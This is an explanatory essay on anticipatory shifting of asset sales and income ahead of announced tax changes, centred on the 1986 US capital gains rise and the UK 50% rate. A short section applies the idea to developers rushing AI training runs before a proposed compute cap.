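# How people and firms act ahead of announced tax changes, and what this suggests about AI training before a compute cap

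## Announced tax changes and the time they leave to act

In 1985 US taxpayers reported $166.4 billion of long-term capital gains, which are profits from selling shares, land and other assets held for some time. In 1986, with a higher tax on these gains due to start the following January, they reported $324.8 billion, as Auerbach noted in *Capital Gains Taxation in the United States* (1988).

Anticipatory shifting means moving an activity to an earlier date because a less favourable rule is coming. People do it with asset sales, dividends, bonuses and car purchases. AI developers might do it too. Several research groups have proposed international limits on the computation used to train an AI model, and if governments announced such a limit before it took effect, developers would have a reason to train early. Tax changes are a good place to look for evidence of how much training they could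 bring forward, because the dates are public and the size of the incentive is known to the percentage point.

### Four dates and a window

An announced tax change has four important dates: when people first expect it, when the government or a legislator publishes it, when the legislature enacts it, and when the new rate takes effect. Leeper, Walker and Yang (2009), in *Fiscal Foresight and Information Flows*, call the time between proposal and passage the legislative lag, and the time between signature and effective date the implementation lag. Estimates of the two together range from a couple of months to two years or more. The notice window is close to this total, but it starts when people come to expect the change. That may be before anybody has drafted a bill, or long after if nobody thinks the bill will pass.

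The Tax Reform Act of 1986, the law behind the 1986 surge, had a long and public history. The dates below come from Leeper and colleagues and the Los Angeles Times' *Tax Revision Milestones*. The detail of the June vote comes from Voteview's database of congressional roll calls (*99th Congress > Senate > Vote 529*).

| Date | Step | Time left before the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | President Reagan endorses a reform package | about 19 months |
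| 17 December 1985 | The House of Representatives passes a bill with a top income tax rate of 38% | 12½ months |
| 24 June 1986 | The Senate passes its own version, which taxes capital gains as regular income | just over 6 months |
| August 1986 | House and Senate negotiators agree on a top rate of 28% | 4 to 5 months |
| 22 October 1986 | The Act becomes law | 10 weeks |
| 1 January 1987 | The new rate on gains applies | none |

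Investors who followed the news had six months' warning of roughly the right rate, although only ten weeks remained after enactment. The Senate had passed its bill in June by 97 votes to 3, and that bill grew out of a committee plan with a top bracket of 27%. At the end of 1985, the same investors would have known that reform was likely, but not which of several rival rate schedules would be adopted.

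Financial markets reacted before any of this was settled. On 31 December 1985 the federal funds rate, at which US banks lend to each other overnight, jumped by almost 4.5 percentage points. Leeper and colleagues attribute the jump to traders who thought reform was more likely to take effect during 1986 after the House vote two weeks earlier. The traders had the year wrong, and the rate spiked again at the end of 1986, when the change was a day or two away. So "first expectation" can rarely be dated to a single moment, because the probability people assign to a change climbs over time, sometimes falls back, and differs from one person to the next.

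Researchers therefore have to infer when people began to expect a tax change, and their results depend on how they do it. In work that Leeper and colleagues review, Steigerwald and Stuart studied business investment around major tax laws and concluded that firms had 16.5 months of foresight before the 1986 reform, but only 4.5 months before the changes of 1954, 1962 and 1981. Poterba studied household consumption around five tax laws and found little sign that people acted ahead. Poterba called this finding tentative because the test assumed that expectations changed in the month a law passed Congress, and would probably miss a response if households had been revising their views gradually. *Quantitative Effects of Fiscal Foresight* instead uses the gap between the yields on US municipal and Treasury bonds to identify news about future taxes. Interest on municipal bonds is free of federal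 income tax, so they become more attractive relative to Treasury bonds when investors expect higher tax rates.

Firms can act even before a tax change becomes law. House and Shapiro, also in Leeper and colleagues' review, estimate that firms began to buy more of the equipment that would qualify for a new tax break after the House of Representatives passed the bill in October 2001. The president signed it in March 2002.

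An announced tax cut, by contrast, gives people a reason to wait. The 1986 Act lowered the top corporate rate from 46% to 34%, so many companies had a reason to delay income until the lower rate applied. It also raised the rate on capital gains, which gave investors a reason to sell assets in the same months, before the increase. Scholes, Wilson and Wolfson found that firms put off booking revenue or brought expenses forward into the high-tax year.

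### What the seller keeps

The tax rate that matters for one more sale is the marginal rate, which applies to the next dollar of income, rather than the average rate. Capital gains are usually taxed only on realization, when the owner sells the asset and the gain built up over the years becomes taxable all at once. Under US law, the gain escapes income tax entirely if the owner holds the asset until death. Owners therefore have a good deal of choice over when and whether they pay.

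The 1986 Act raised the top rate on gains from 20% to 28%. On a gain of $1,000, an investor paying the top rate kept $800 by selling in December 1986 and $720 by selling in January 1987. The net-of-tax share, which is one minus the marginal rate, fell from 80% to 72%, so the investor kept one tenth less after the change.

To say how strongly people respond, economists use an elasticity. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2012), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, define it for reported income as

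e = [(1 − τ) / z] × [∂z / ∂(1 − τ)]

where z is reported income and τ is the marginal rate. In words, it is the percentage by which reported income rises when the net-of-tax share rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the drop of one tenth in the example would lower realizations by about 5%.

Studies of capital gains often divide the percentage change in realizations by the percentage change in the tax rate itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026), written for the US Congress, does this and leaves off the minus sign. Going from 20% to 28% raises the tax rate by 40%, so the same 5% fall in realizations now gives an elasticity of 0.125. For small changes, this elasticity equals the one based on the net-of-tax rate multiplied by τ/(1 − τ), which is a quarter at a 20% tax rate. Anyone comparing elasticities across studies therefore has to check which kind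 each one is.

Saez and colleagues stress that an elasticity depends on the tax system, particularly on how many deductions and ways to avoid tax the system offers. An estimate made under one set of rules may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

### Moving a sale and giving it up

Investors may sell more in the year before a tax rise than in the year after for two reasons. They may sell in December what they would otherwise have sold in March, a transitory response that changes the timing of sales and fades once the new rate is in force. Or the higher rate may lead them to sell less in every later year, which is a permanent response.

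Comparing the years just before and after a tax change can be badly misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose investors normally realize $100 billion of gains a year, and the rate is about to rise from 20% to 28%. They move $30 billion of sales from the first year of the new rate into the last year of the old one and change nothing else. Realizations are $130 billion, then $70 billion, then $100 billion every year after that. An analyst who compares the first two years finds that realizations fell 46% and revenue fell from $26 billion to $19.6 billion, so the higher rate seems to lose money. But from the third year on, it raises $28 billion a year, compared with $20 billion under the old rate. The two-year comparison implies an elasticity of about 4.6 with respect to the net-of-tax share, although the permanent elasticity is zero.

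Saez and colleagues warn that a revenue loss in one year is misleading if gains in other years offset it. For example, after the US raised top income tax rates in 1993, Feldstein and Feenberg compared 1992 with 1993 and found a large elasticity among high earners. When Goolsbee extended the data to 1995, the elasticity fell to 0.4. Leeper and colleagues attribute the difference to high earners who saw the increase coming and took bonuses and stock option profits in 1992.

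The Congressional Research Service sees little reason to expect a surprise tax rise to have the same effect. Investors who have no warning cannot sell at the old rate, and they continue to hold the assets they were already keeping because of the tax on their gains. Realizations might dip a little at first, but there would be no surge before the rise and no matching drop after it.

In 1990 the distinction mattered for the federal budget. The administration of George H. W. Bush wanted to cut the tax on capital gains, and the cost of the cut depended on how much more investors would sell. Published estimates of the elasticity of sales with respect to the tax rate ranged from 0.3 to almost 4. For a small cut, the revenue loss is the loss expected if sales did not change, multiplied by one minus the elasticity. The administration used an elasticity of 0.98, which made the cut almost free. Congress's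 Joint Committee on Taxation used 0.76, which left about a quarter of the loss expected with no change in sales.

The highest estimates came from comparing individual taxpayers, and timing had probably inflated them. Wealthy people's incomes go up and down, and they tend to sell assets in years when their tax rate is low. Comparing high-rate and low-rate taxpayers in a given year can therefore make a temporary response look like a lasting one. In 1994, Burman and Randolph separated the two by using differences in tax rates between US states, which persist for years, to estimate the permanent response, and swings in a taxpayer's own rate to estimate the transitory one. Their permanent elasticity was 0.18, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their transitory elasticity was 6.45, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2019), an earlier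 edition of the same report.

A gap that wide is plausible because investors can realize decades of accumulated gains in a single year. In the long run they cannot realize more gains than their assets produce, which limits the permanent response. The Congressional Research Service uses this limit to argue that the permanent elasticity can be no higher than 0.29 to 0.45, depending on trading costs.

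A 2015 study by Dowd, McClelland and Muthitacharoen put the permanent elasticity higher, at 0.90. The Congressional Research Service suspects that this estimate still includes some timing effects, because the study relies on tax rates in neighbouring years to separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Revenue estimates depend heavily on which elasticity is used. Raising US capital gains rates by five percentage points would have brought in $69 billion in 2025 if nobody changed their behaviour. The Congressional Research Service estimates $44 billion to $55 billion using its own preferred elasticities, and around $20 billion using the one the Joint Committee appears to use.

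Forecasters can also go wrong by missing a shift that has already happened. During the debate over the proposed cut, they did not yet have the data on the 1986 surge. A tax cut normally encourages investors to sell assets that have risen in value and that they have been holding back, but many had already sold theirs in 1986, and the Congressional Research Service judges that a cut in 1990 was unlikely to have caused another large increase in sales.

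### Training runs and a cap on compute

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A small cluster of chips working for months can therefore reach the same total as a large one working for days. A compute cap would forbid runs above a stated total. The proposals collected in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) set the limit at various points between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

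Such a rule has to deal with models that already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but letting people go on using larger models trained before the agreement enters into force, since many of them have already been released for anyone to download. This kind of exemption, known as grandfathering, rewards developers for finishing before the cap. A developer who finishes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP the day before the cap takes effect keeps the model, but starting the same run a day later would be illegal. Missing the date would therefore lose the developer the whole model, whereas an investor who missed the end of 1986 lost $80 on a gain of $1,000. The proposal would limit the reward for rushing by also banning further training of older models beyond 10²³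 FLOP, so a developer could keep a model it had rushed to finish but could not improve it much.

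## When acting early pays, and how the shift is measured

Moving income or a purchase ahead of a tax rise pays if the tax saved exceeds the cost of the move. The saving is usually easy to work out. Saez (2016) calculated in *Taxing the Rich More* that before US tax rates rose in January 2013, top earners could save about $9.50 on every $100 of capital income they moved into 2012 and about $6.50 on every $100 of pay. The cost depends much more on what is being moved. People who act early normally pay the tax sooner and lose the return on that money. They may also have to pay for brokers or storage. A buyer in a hurry may accept a worse product or a higher price, and the effort is wasted if the legislature drops the tax rise.

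Suppose someone plans to buy a $30,000 car in eight months, but the sales tax will rise by five percentage points before then. Buying today saves $1,500 in tax but costs $1,000 in interest, at an annual rate of 5%. If the dealer knows about the deadline and cuts the usual discount by $600, buying early is no longer worthwhile unless the buyer values having the new car sooner.

Rescheduling a share sale is much cheaper, because the owner can buy the same shares back the same day. Companies can also reschedule sales cheaply. Scholes, Wilson and Wolfson (1992), in *Firms' Responses to Anticipated Reductions in Tax Rates*, estimated that 812 firms deferred nearly $20 billion of sales to wait for the 1986 Act's lower corporate rate, and saved an average of about $500,000 each, or only about two cents per dollar of deferred sales.

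People do not always take an available tax saving. Top earners could have cut their tax by another $4.60 for every $100 of charitable donations they put off from 2012 to 2013, since a deduction is worth more when tax rates are higher. Saez found no sign that they delayed donations. Their donations rose in 2012, along with their incomes, and fell in 2013.

### The break-even date for a sale

The rise in the US capital gains rate from 20% to 28% makes a convenient worked case. An investor has a gain of $1,000 and would otherwise sell in N years. Selling now costs $200 in tax today, and waiting costs $280 in N years. To compare the two, let the $200 grow at r, the annual return the investor earns after tax. Selling now is better if

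0.20(1 + r)^N < 0.28

which is the same as N < ln(1.4) / ln(1 + r). At a return of 5% the break-even point is about 6.9 years, and at 8% it is about 4.4 years. Any growth in the investment after today drops out of the comparison, because the investor pays 28% on it either way.

| Sale otherwise planned in | Gain from selling now, 5% return | Gain from selling now, 8% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $70 | $64 |
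| 3 years | $48 | $28 |
| 5 years | $25 | −$14 |
| 7 years | −$1 | −$63 |
| 10 years | −$46 | −$152 |

(Dollars at the date of the planned sale, per $1,000 of gain.)

Investors who were about to sell anyway therefore have the most to gain, so the shortfall after the rise should be deepest at first and then fade over several years.

The formula leaves out several important factors, the largest of which is probably the exemption for gains held until death. If p is the chance that the investor never sells, the expected tax rate from waiting is 0.28(1 − p). This is below 20% once p exceeds two in seven, so an investor with a 30% chance of never selling should not sell early at any interest rate. Doubt about whether the tax rise will pass also weakens the case for selling early. At even odds, the break-even point at a 5% return falls from 6.9 years to 3.7. The formula also assumes that the investor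 has the cash to pay the tax and that the planned sale date is fixed, although a higher rate is a reason to hold longer.

### Counting what moved

Two measures describe the size of a shift and what happened to it afterwards. Both compare actual activity with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the announced change. If A is actual activity in a month and C is the counterfactual, then

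months moved = [sum of (A − C) before the effective date] / [C in a normal month]

reversal share = [sum of (C − A) after the effective date] / [sum of (A − C) before it]

Suppose furniture shops in a town normally sell $10 million a month. In the three months before a sales tax rise, they sell $11 million, $13 million and $18 million. That is $12 million more than usual, so 1.2 months of normal sales moved. In the three months after the rise, they sell $4 million, $7 million and $9 million, and then sales return to normal. The shortfall is $10 million out of the $12 million, so the reversal share is 83%. The other $2 million may be furniture people would otherwise have bought years later or never.

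The reversal share is harder to interpret when the higher tax also reduces activity permanently, because the lasting reduction adds to the shortfall. In the UK, for example, the government announced in 2009 that the tax rate on income above £150,000 would rise from 40% to 50% in April 2010. People with incomes above that level reacted by taking income early, which is called forestalling in Britain. According to BBC News' *Budget 2012* (2012), the tax authority, HMRC, estimated that they brought forward £16 billion to £18 billion, and that the group's income in the first year of the new rate would otherwise have been around £107 billion. The upper figure is about two months of the group's income.

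Browne and Phillips (2017) later used fuller data in *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate*. They estimated an excess of £17.1 billion in the last year of the old rate and a shortfall of £16.2 billion in the first year of the new one, a reversal share of 95%. But they estimate that only about 45% of the income people moved came out of the following year. The reversal share is higher because it counts the whole shortfall, the rest of which they attribute to people reporting less income because of the higher rate.

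### What would have happened anyway

The simplest counterfactual is the previous year's level or a continuation of the trend. The choice makes a large difference in Auerbach's annual figures for US capital gains. If investors would otherwise have realized the same amount in 1986 as in 1985, the excess in 1986 equaled 11.4 months of normal realizations. But share prices were rising fast, and if realizations would instead have risen in proportion to the S&P 500, the excess was about 6.5 months.

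A comparison group that the tax change does not affect can help to separate the response from other changes in the economy. HMRC's comparison group was people with incomes of £115,000 to £150,000. Using data going back to 1995, HMRC estimated how incomes above £150,000 usually moved with the comparison group's incomes and with share prices. It then used this relationship to predict what top incomes would have been at the old tax rate.

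The method depends on accurate data for the comparison group, people with incomes just below the threshold. HMRC's early analysis used tax returns from people who had filed promptly, which showed the group's income rising by 6% in the first year of the 50% rate. In the full data it fell by 4%. A larger share of the group than usual had filed on time, which Browne and Phillips attributed partly to HMRC's efforts to improve compliance. Since the group's income fell, top incomes would probably have fallen somewhat even without the 50% rate, so the estimated shortfall dropped from about £21 billion to £16.2 billion.

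HMRC then had to decide how much of the shortfall was shifted income. It looked at people whose income from a given source had been stable for three years. If their income in the last year of the old rate was less than double the normal amount, HMRC assumed that all of the extra came from the following year. If it was more than double, HMRC assumed that one normal year's income came from the following year and the rest from later years. HMRC estimated this way that about 70% of the shifted income came from the following year. Browne and Phillips object that the method ignores what these people went on to report. Many who were assumed to have shifted all of the following year's income still declared income from the same source in that year. Counting only the actual shortfall in their income gives the lower figure of 45%.

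With HMRC's 70%, the updated data give a lasting response of £4.3 billion and an elasticity of 0.31. With 45%, the lasting response is about twice as large and the elasticity is 0.58. HMRC's original estimate of 0.48 implied that the 50% rate raised a little money, whereas 0.58 implies that it lost some. HMRC also tried assuming that top incomes would have grown by 3% a year, which gave 0.82. Browne and Phillips warn that the margins of error are wide enough to include all of these estimates and zero.

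Later data did not settle the matter. The government had described the 50% rate as temporary, and in 2012 it announced a cut to 45% from April 2013, so people who had brought income forward now had a reason to delay it. *The impact of forestalling on income tax receipts*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, describes both shifts. The early shift lowered the tax due for two years after the rise, and by then people were already putting income off until the cut, so no year in between showed what top earners would report at a settled rate of 50%.

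Following the same individuals from year to year introduces another error. Many people are in the top 1% because they have had an unusually good year, and their incomes will drop back whatever happens to taxes. Americans in the top 1% in 1992 reported an average of $460,000 that year and $400,000 in 1993, when top tax rates rose. Those in the top 1% in 1993 reported an average of $430,000 that year. As Saez and colleagues point out, tracking the 1992 group doubles the measured drop and raises the estimated elasticity from 1.0 to 1.4.

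Monthly data make a shift much easier to see. In 2010, Denmark cut the marginal tax rate for about a quarter of employees, for some from 63% to 56%. In annual figures, lower pay in 2009 followed by higher pay in 2010 could mean that people worked more because they kept more of their pay. But some taxpayers had moved salary payments from the end of 2009 to January 2010, according to a summary of the research by Skov, Kreiner and Leth-Petersen. Their paper, *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income*, used monthly payroll records for every Danish employee and estimated an elasticity of 0.1 with the shifting included, and close to zero after removing it.

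### One shift counted twice

Comparing the last year before a tax rise with the first year after it counts shifted income twice, once as an excess in the earlier year and again as a shortfall in the later one. Let Y be normal income, S the income that people report a year early, and P the lasting reduction caused by the higher rate. Reported income is Y + S in the year before the rise and Y − P − S in the year after, so it falls by P + 2S.

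Suppose a group of executives normally reports £100 million of income a year, and their tax rate is about to rise from 40% to 50%. They move £6 million of income from the first year of the new rate into the last year of the old one, and earn £2 million a year less from then on. They report £106 million, then £92 million, then £98 million every year after that. Reported income falls by £14 million between the first two years, and £12 million of that is the shifted £6 million counted twice. The elasticity from those two years, using logarithms for the percentage changes, is 0.78. Comparing the £92 million with a normal year's £100 million counts the shift once and gives 0.46. Comparing £98 million with £100 million leaves the shift out and gives the lasting elasticity, 0.11.

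For the same reason, months moved has to be measured from the counterfactual up to the surge. Measuring from the slump instead would roughly double the estimate.

Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out the years on either side of the change, but their estimates then depend more on what they assume would have happened without it. In Saez's work on the 2013 tax rise, the incomes of the top 1% between 2012 and 2013 imply an elasticity of 1.18 assuming their share of national income would otherwise have stayed the same, and 1.52 assuming it would have kept growing at its 2009 to 2011 pace. Both estimates are large, and both include the double count. Between 2011 and 2015, which leaves out the surge and the slump, the elasticity is about 0.3 assuming that growth would have continued, but −1.0 assuming a constant share. A negative elasticity would mean that people reported more income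 because their taxes went up, so Saez rejects the assumption of a constant share. But the 0.3 depends on four years of assumed growth, so it is much less certain than the finding of a large short-run shift.

Ignoring expectations causes a similar mistake. Before 1986, economists mostly related capital gains realizations to the current tax rate. By Auerbach's figures, the average marginal rate on gains was 13.9% in 1985 and 14.4% in 1986, a difference far too small to explain why realizations nearly doubled. Auerbach concluded that the rate change investors expected might matter more than the level of the rate.

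### Slemrod's ranking of responses

In *Tax Systems*, the economist Joel Slemrod (2002) argues that responses to taxation form a hierarchy. The timing of transactions responds most, followed by financial and accounting changes, such as reporting the same profit under a different tax or in a different country. Real activity, meaning how much people work, save and invest, responds least.

The ranking grew out of two US reforms, the tax cuts of 1981 and the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Slemrod (1992), in *Do Taxes Matter?*, found that the economy had responded to them much less than enthusiasts for tax cuts had expected. Labour supply, saving and investment did not change markedly, but reported income did. The top rate on ordinary income fell from 50% in 1986 to 28% in 1988, and the richest taxpayers' reported incomes jumped. Most of the increase came from changes in timing and from shifting, such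 as moving business profits from corporate tax returns to the owners' personal ones.

Slemrod's leading example of a timing response is the sale of assets. Burman, Clausing and O'Hare (1994), in *Tax Reform and Realizations of Capital Gains in 1986*, examined records of individual sales and found large responses to temporary tax changes. Slemrod also lists large timing effects for stock options, foreign investment, marriages and births. The timing of deaths also shifts slightly around changes in the estate tax, though some families may only be misreporting the date.

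Later studies of pay and profits mostly agree with the earlier findings. Goolsbee (1997), in *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, found that the fall in executives' taxable income after the 1993 tax rise was almost entirely due to timing. *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?* attributes 6.1 percentage points of a 9.1% reduction in companies' taxable income to accounting, such as the dating of revenue and expenses, and the other 3.0 points, still a substantial share, to real changes in the scale of operations.

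Other evidence is hard to reconcile with a response that was nearly all timing. Auten and Kawano, in *How the Rich Respond to Tax Rate Increases*, tried to separate shifting from longer-run responses to the 1993 tax increase and still estimated a taxable income elasticity of 0.78 to 1.25. That estimate does not show that real activity responded strongly, because taxable income also falls when people find lasting ways to avoid tax. Timing responses can also be small. When the US cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2018, companies claimed deductions early and delayed income, but *Corporate Behavioral Responses to TCJA for Tax Years 2017–2018* estimates shifting elasticities of only about 0.1.

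The evidence for the middle of the ranking looks weaker than the evidence for the bottom. Frydman and Molloy (2009), in *Does Tax Policy Affect Executive Compensation?*, studied top executives at 101 large US companies from 1946 to 2005. Total taxable pay hardly responded to tax rates, even in the decades when rates were very high, which they take as support for Slemrod's view of real decisions. But the mix of salary, stock options and deferred bonuses did not respond either, although choosing between them is a financial change that should be easy to make. They suggest that firms may have wanted to keep the pay of their top officers in line with one another.

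The ranking may also partly reflect which responses come first. People can bring a sale forward in a week, whereas changing careers or building up less wealth takes years. Saez and colleagues note that most studies look no more than five years ahead and cannot convincingly identify very long-run effects.

The categories overlap. Bringing forward a foreign investment changes the timing of a real activity, and the investor needs a project ready before the deadline. Training an AI model early would be the same kind of shift. The developer would need the chips in place, so the large responses for share sales are a poor guide to how much training could move.

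Slemrod also points out that real activity may respond little to a tax because people have easier ways to respond. Someone who can avoid the estate tax cheaply has no need to save less. A small real response is then weak evidence of what people would do if they couldn't avoid the tax so easily. Some real activity also exists only because of its accounting advantages. For many years the income of US companies' affiliates in Puerto Rico went almost untaxed, and Slemrod reports evidence that US companies invested on the island mainly because they could shift profits there.

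## The rush to sell assets before the 1987 capital gains rise

Before 1987, US taxpayers could exclude 60% of a long-term gain from their taxable income. At the top income tax rate of 50%, the tax on the remaining 40% came to 20% of the whole gain. The Tax Reform Act ended this exclusion. It also cut ordinary income tax rates, but not by enough to offset this, so the top rate on gains rose to 28% in 1987. From 1988, taxpayers just below the highest incomes paid 33%, according to Toder and Ozanne's *How Capital Gains Tax Rates Affect Revenues* (1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office.

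Many sellers had been paying much less than the top rate. Lindsey (1987), in *Capital Gains Taxes Under the Tax Reform Act of 1986*, calculated that the average marginal rate for people with long-term gains would rise from 9.2% to 20.5% in 1987. The rate would quadruple for people with incomes under $10,000 and rise from 16.1% to 27.1% for people with incomes above $200,000. That top group mattered most because it realized over 42% of all long-term gains in 1984.

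### December 1986

Much of the extra selling came in the last month before the deadline. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of taxpayer data in which gains in December 1986 were seven times those of December 1985. Gains in 1985 averaged about $14 billion a month. If December 1985 was an average month, the extra gains in December 1986 came to about $85 billion, which equals six months of normal gains and more than half of the increase for the whole year. These figures would be higher if December 1985 was busier than average.

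Some investors had sold sooner, and they seem to have followed the news from Congress. The Senate Finance Committee radically changed the House bill, as Gephardt and Wessel recount in *Tax Reform and Capital Gains*. Burman and colleagues found that sales of shares rose and fell during 1986 as Congress debated the increase.

Their study treats the reform as a natural experiment. Once Congress had passed the Act, the 20% top rate in place since 1981 became temporary, with a few months left to run. They modeled how taxpayers should respond to a temporary rate and tested the model on records of individual sales from a panel of tax returns that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began following in 1985. They found large responses that were generally consistent with the model.

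### How many months moved

If gains had stayed at their 1985 level without the reform, the excess in 1986 was 11.4 months of normal gains. But gains had been growing quickly, by 35% in 1983, 16% in 1984 and 22% in 1985. If they had grown by another 20% in 1986 without the reform, they would have reached $199.7 billion. The excess is then $125.1 billion, which means 7.5 months of normal gains moved into 1986. Assuming 35% growth, as in 1983, reduces the figure to 5.4 months.

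The baseline matters so much in a rising market because a gain is an asset's price minus what the owner paid for it, so it grows by a larger percentage than the price does. If an investor bought a share for $60 and its price rises 15% from $100, the gain goes from $40 to $55, an increase of 38%. An investor who sells the same number of shares every year will therefore report sharply higher gains in a good year, and a flat baseline attributes all of that increase to the tax change. The estimate of 6.5 months assumes that gains grow in line with share prices, but even that may not allow for enough growth.

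In the Congressional Research Service's slightly different series, gains rose from $170.6 billion in 1985 to $324.4 billion in 1986, then fell to $144.2 billion in 1987. The reversal share, meaning the 1987 shortfall as a percentage of the 1986 excess, depends on the baseline even more than months moved does. It is 17% if gains would otherwise have stayed at their 1985 level, 51% if they would have grown by 20% in 1986 and then levelled off, and 85% if they would have grown by 20% in both years. All three figures include any lasting response to the higher rate and the effect of the stock market crash of 19 October 1987.

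### Who sold, and what

The IRS panel covered 12,980 tax returns, mostly from people with high incomes. In *How Sales of Capital Assets Were Affected by the Tax Reform Act*, Longton, Sailer and Wilson used the panel to estimate what taxpayers across the country had sold.

| Value of sales, $ billion | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | Change, 1985 to 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 174.3 | 331.7 | 291.5 | +90% |
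| Main homes | 99.9 | 119.3 | 147.2 | +19% |
| Rental property | 38.4 | 53.5 | 45.3 | +39% |
| Government bonds | 35.4 | 50.4 | 75.3 | +42% |
| Business property | 28.8 | 21.7 | 21.4 | −25% |
| Partnerships and S corporations | 19.2 | 45.2 | 28.8 | +135% |
| Mutual funds | 16.6 | 40.1 | 41.3 | +142% |
| All assets, including others | 481.1 | 733.4 | 748.0 | +52% |

Shares account for more than 60% of the increase in 1986. Homeowners had little reason to hurry, since they could postpone the tax indefinitely by buying another home of at least equal value within two years. Stakes in partnerships and S corporations (companies whose profits are taxed on the owners' personal returns) are usually harder to sell than listed shares, but their sales more than doubled. The coming rise in the capital gains rate may not have been the only cause. Many people had invested in partnerships and rental property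 to produce losses they could deduct from other income, and the same Act restricted those deductions.

About 7.6 million taxpayers sold assets in 1986, according to the panel's estimates, almost exactly as many as in 1985. Some 3.1 million of the 1986 sellers had sold nothing the year before, and they realized $94.5 billion of the year's $308.2 billion in gains. A similar number had sold in 1985 but did not sell in 1986. So the surge came partly from people who did not normally sell every year, as one would expect if they were drawing on gains built up over a long time.

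The number of transactions rose from 36.6 million in 1986 to 40.2 million in 1987, and the total sale price rose slightly, but gains fell by more than 40%. Gains per dollar of sales fell from 42 cents to 23 cents. This would happen if investors had already sold the assets with the largest gains, or if they had sold shares in December and bought them back, because the gain on the new shares starts from the December price. The stock market crash must have contributed too, as losses nearly doubled to $56 billion. Longton and colleagues note that a year with a crash is a poor one for testing whether a higher tax rate discourages people from selling.

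### Trading in winners and losers

Stock market trading volume provides a separate check. Investors normally have a tax reason to sell shares that have lost value in December, to deduct the loss that year, and to hold shares that have gained until January, to delay the tax by a year. The coming rate rise gave them a reason to sell the shares that had gained in December 1986 instead.

Bolster, Lindsey and Mitrusi (1988), in *Tax Induced Trading*, tested this on companies listed in New York, using between 1,272 and 1,578 each year. For each company and month, they divided the number of shares traded by the monthly average over the previous 12 months. They used three years of data to estimate how this ratio usually moved with the same ratio for the whole market, then predicted each company's ratio for the following year. They defined abnormal volume as the actual ratio minus the predicted one.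 They then sorted companies into five groups by the change in share price over the 23 months to the end of November, and compared December 1986 with the Decembers of 1980 to 1985.

| Change in share price over 23 months | Abnormal volume, December 1980–85 | Abnormal volume, December 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest losses | +24% | +26% |
| Little change | +12% | +13% |
| Moderate gains | +1% | +10% |
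| Large gains | −1% | +10% |
| Largest gains | −9% | +2% |

Trading volume rose by a statistically significant amount in each of the three groups of stocks with clear gains, but barely changed for stocks with losses. This was surprising because investors who waited until 1987 to take a loss could use it to offset gains taxed at a higher rate. Bolster and colleagues suggest that the limit on deductions explains this. Investors whose losses exceeded their gains could deduct only $3,000 of the excess from other income and had to carry the rest forward, so a loss they took in December 1986 might still save tax at the 1987 rate.

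The reform also disrupted investors' habit of holding recent winners for six months to qualify for the lower long-term rate. In the earlier Decembers, the better a share had done over the previous five months, the lower its abnormal trading volume. This pattern was absent in December 1986, which makes sense because the reform was about to remove most of the advantage of waiting.

An increase of about 10 percentage points looks small beside a sevenfold rise in gains partly because the method predicts each company's volume from market volume in the same month, which removes most of any surge that affected the whole market. Pension funds and other investors who owe no tax on gains also account for much of the trading. The study is good evidence that taxes changed which shares people sold, but it provides little evidence of how much gain they realized.

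### How much of the response lasted

Toder and Ozanne estimated from annual totals for 1954 to 1985 that each additional percentage point on the average marginal tax rate reduced realizations by 3.1% to 3.9%. They warned that the immediate effect of a tax change was probably larger than the permanent one, in which case their figures overstated the long-run response. They could not separate the two effects, and their revenue forecasts did not account for people moving sales between years.

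Auerbach tried to separate the permanent response to tax rates from the temporary one. A standard equation that included only the current tax rate gave an elasticity of 0.56 with respect to that rate. Auerbach then re-estimated the relationship using year-to-year changes and added the change people could have expected in the next year's rate. The permanent elasticity fell to 0.20, and the temporary elasticity was 0.45. This equation, estimated without 1986 data, predicted gains of $265.1 billion for that year, well below the actual $324.8 billion but far above the 1985 level. Adding the 1985 and 1986 data reduced the permanent effect to practically zero.

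Auerbach could not estimate either the permanent effect or the timing effect precisely. To show how much this mattered, he simulated a cut in the rate from 25% to 15% that everybody knew about in advance, under two assumptions that the data could not rule out. If the whole measured response was permanent, realizations rose by 38% in the long run and revenue fell by 17%. If it was mostly timing, as the best estimates implied, realizations fell by 28% in the year before the cut as investors waited, then settled only 3% above their old level, and revenue fell by 38%.

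The same equation suggests that every $10 of gains realized in one year reduces the next year's gains by about $1. That estimate is also imprecise, but it is consistent with a surge made up of sales that investors would otherwise have spread over many later years. The break-even calculation also supports this, since someone facing the 1987 rise could profit from selling several years early.

### Thirteen forecasts

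In a paper published in April 1987, Lindsey forecast the Act's effects by applying the results of five existing studies to a large sample of 1983 tax returns, scaled up to later years.

The five studies had all measured responses to much smaller differences in tax rates. One was by Feldstein, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, and the others were by the Treasury, by Lindsey, by Auten and Clotfelter, and by Minarik, who had reworked the data that Feldstein, Slemrod and Yitzhaki used. Feldstein, Slemrod and Yitzhaki had compared 27,832 taxpayers with sizeable dividends in 1973. The average taxpayer in their sample had $3.50 of gains for every dollar of dividends, and each extra percentage point of tax lowered that figure by about 50 cents. Taken literally, this estimate implies that an increase of seven points would stop the average taxpayer from realizing any gains. To avoid such extreme results, Lindsey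 converted every study's estimate into an elasticity with respect to the net-of-tax share.

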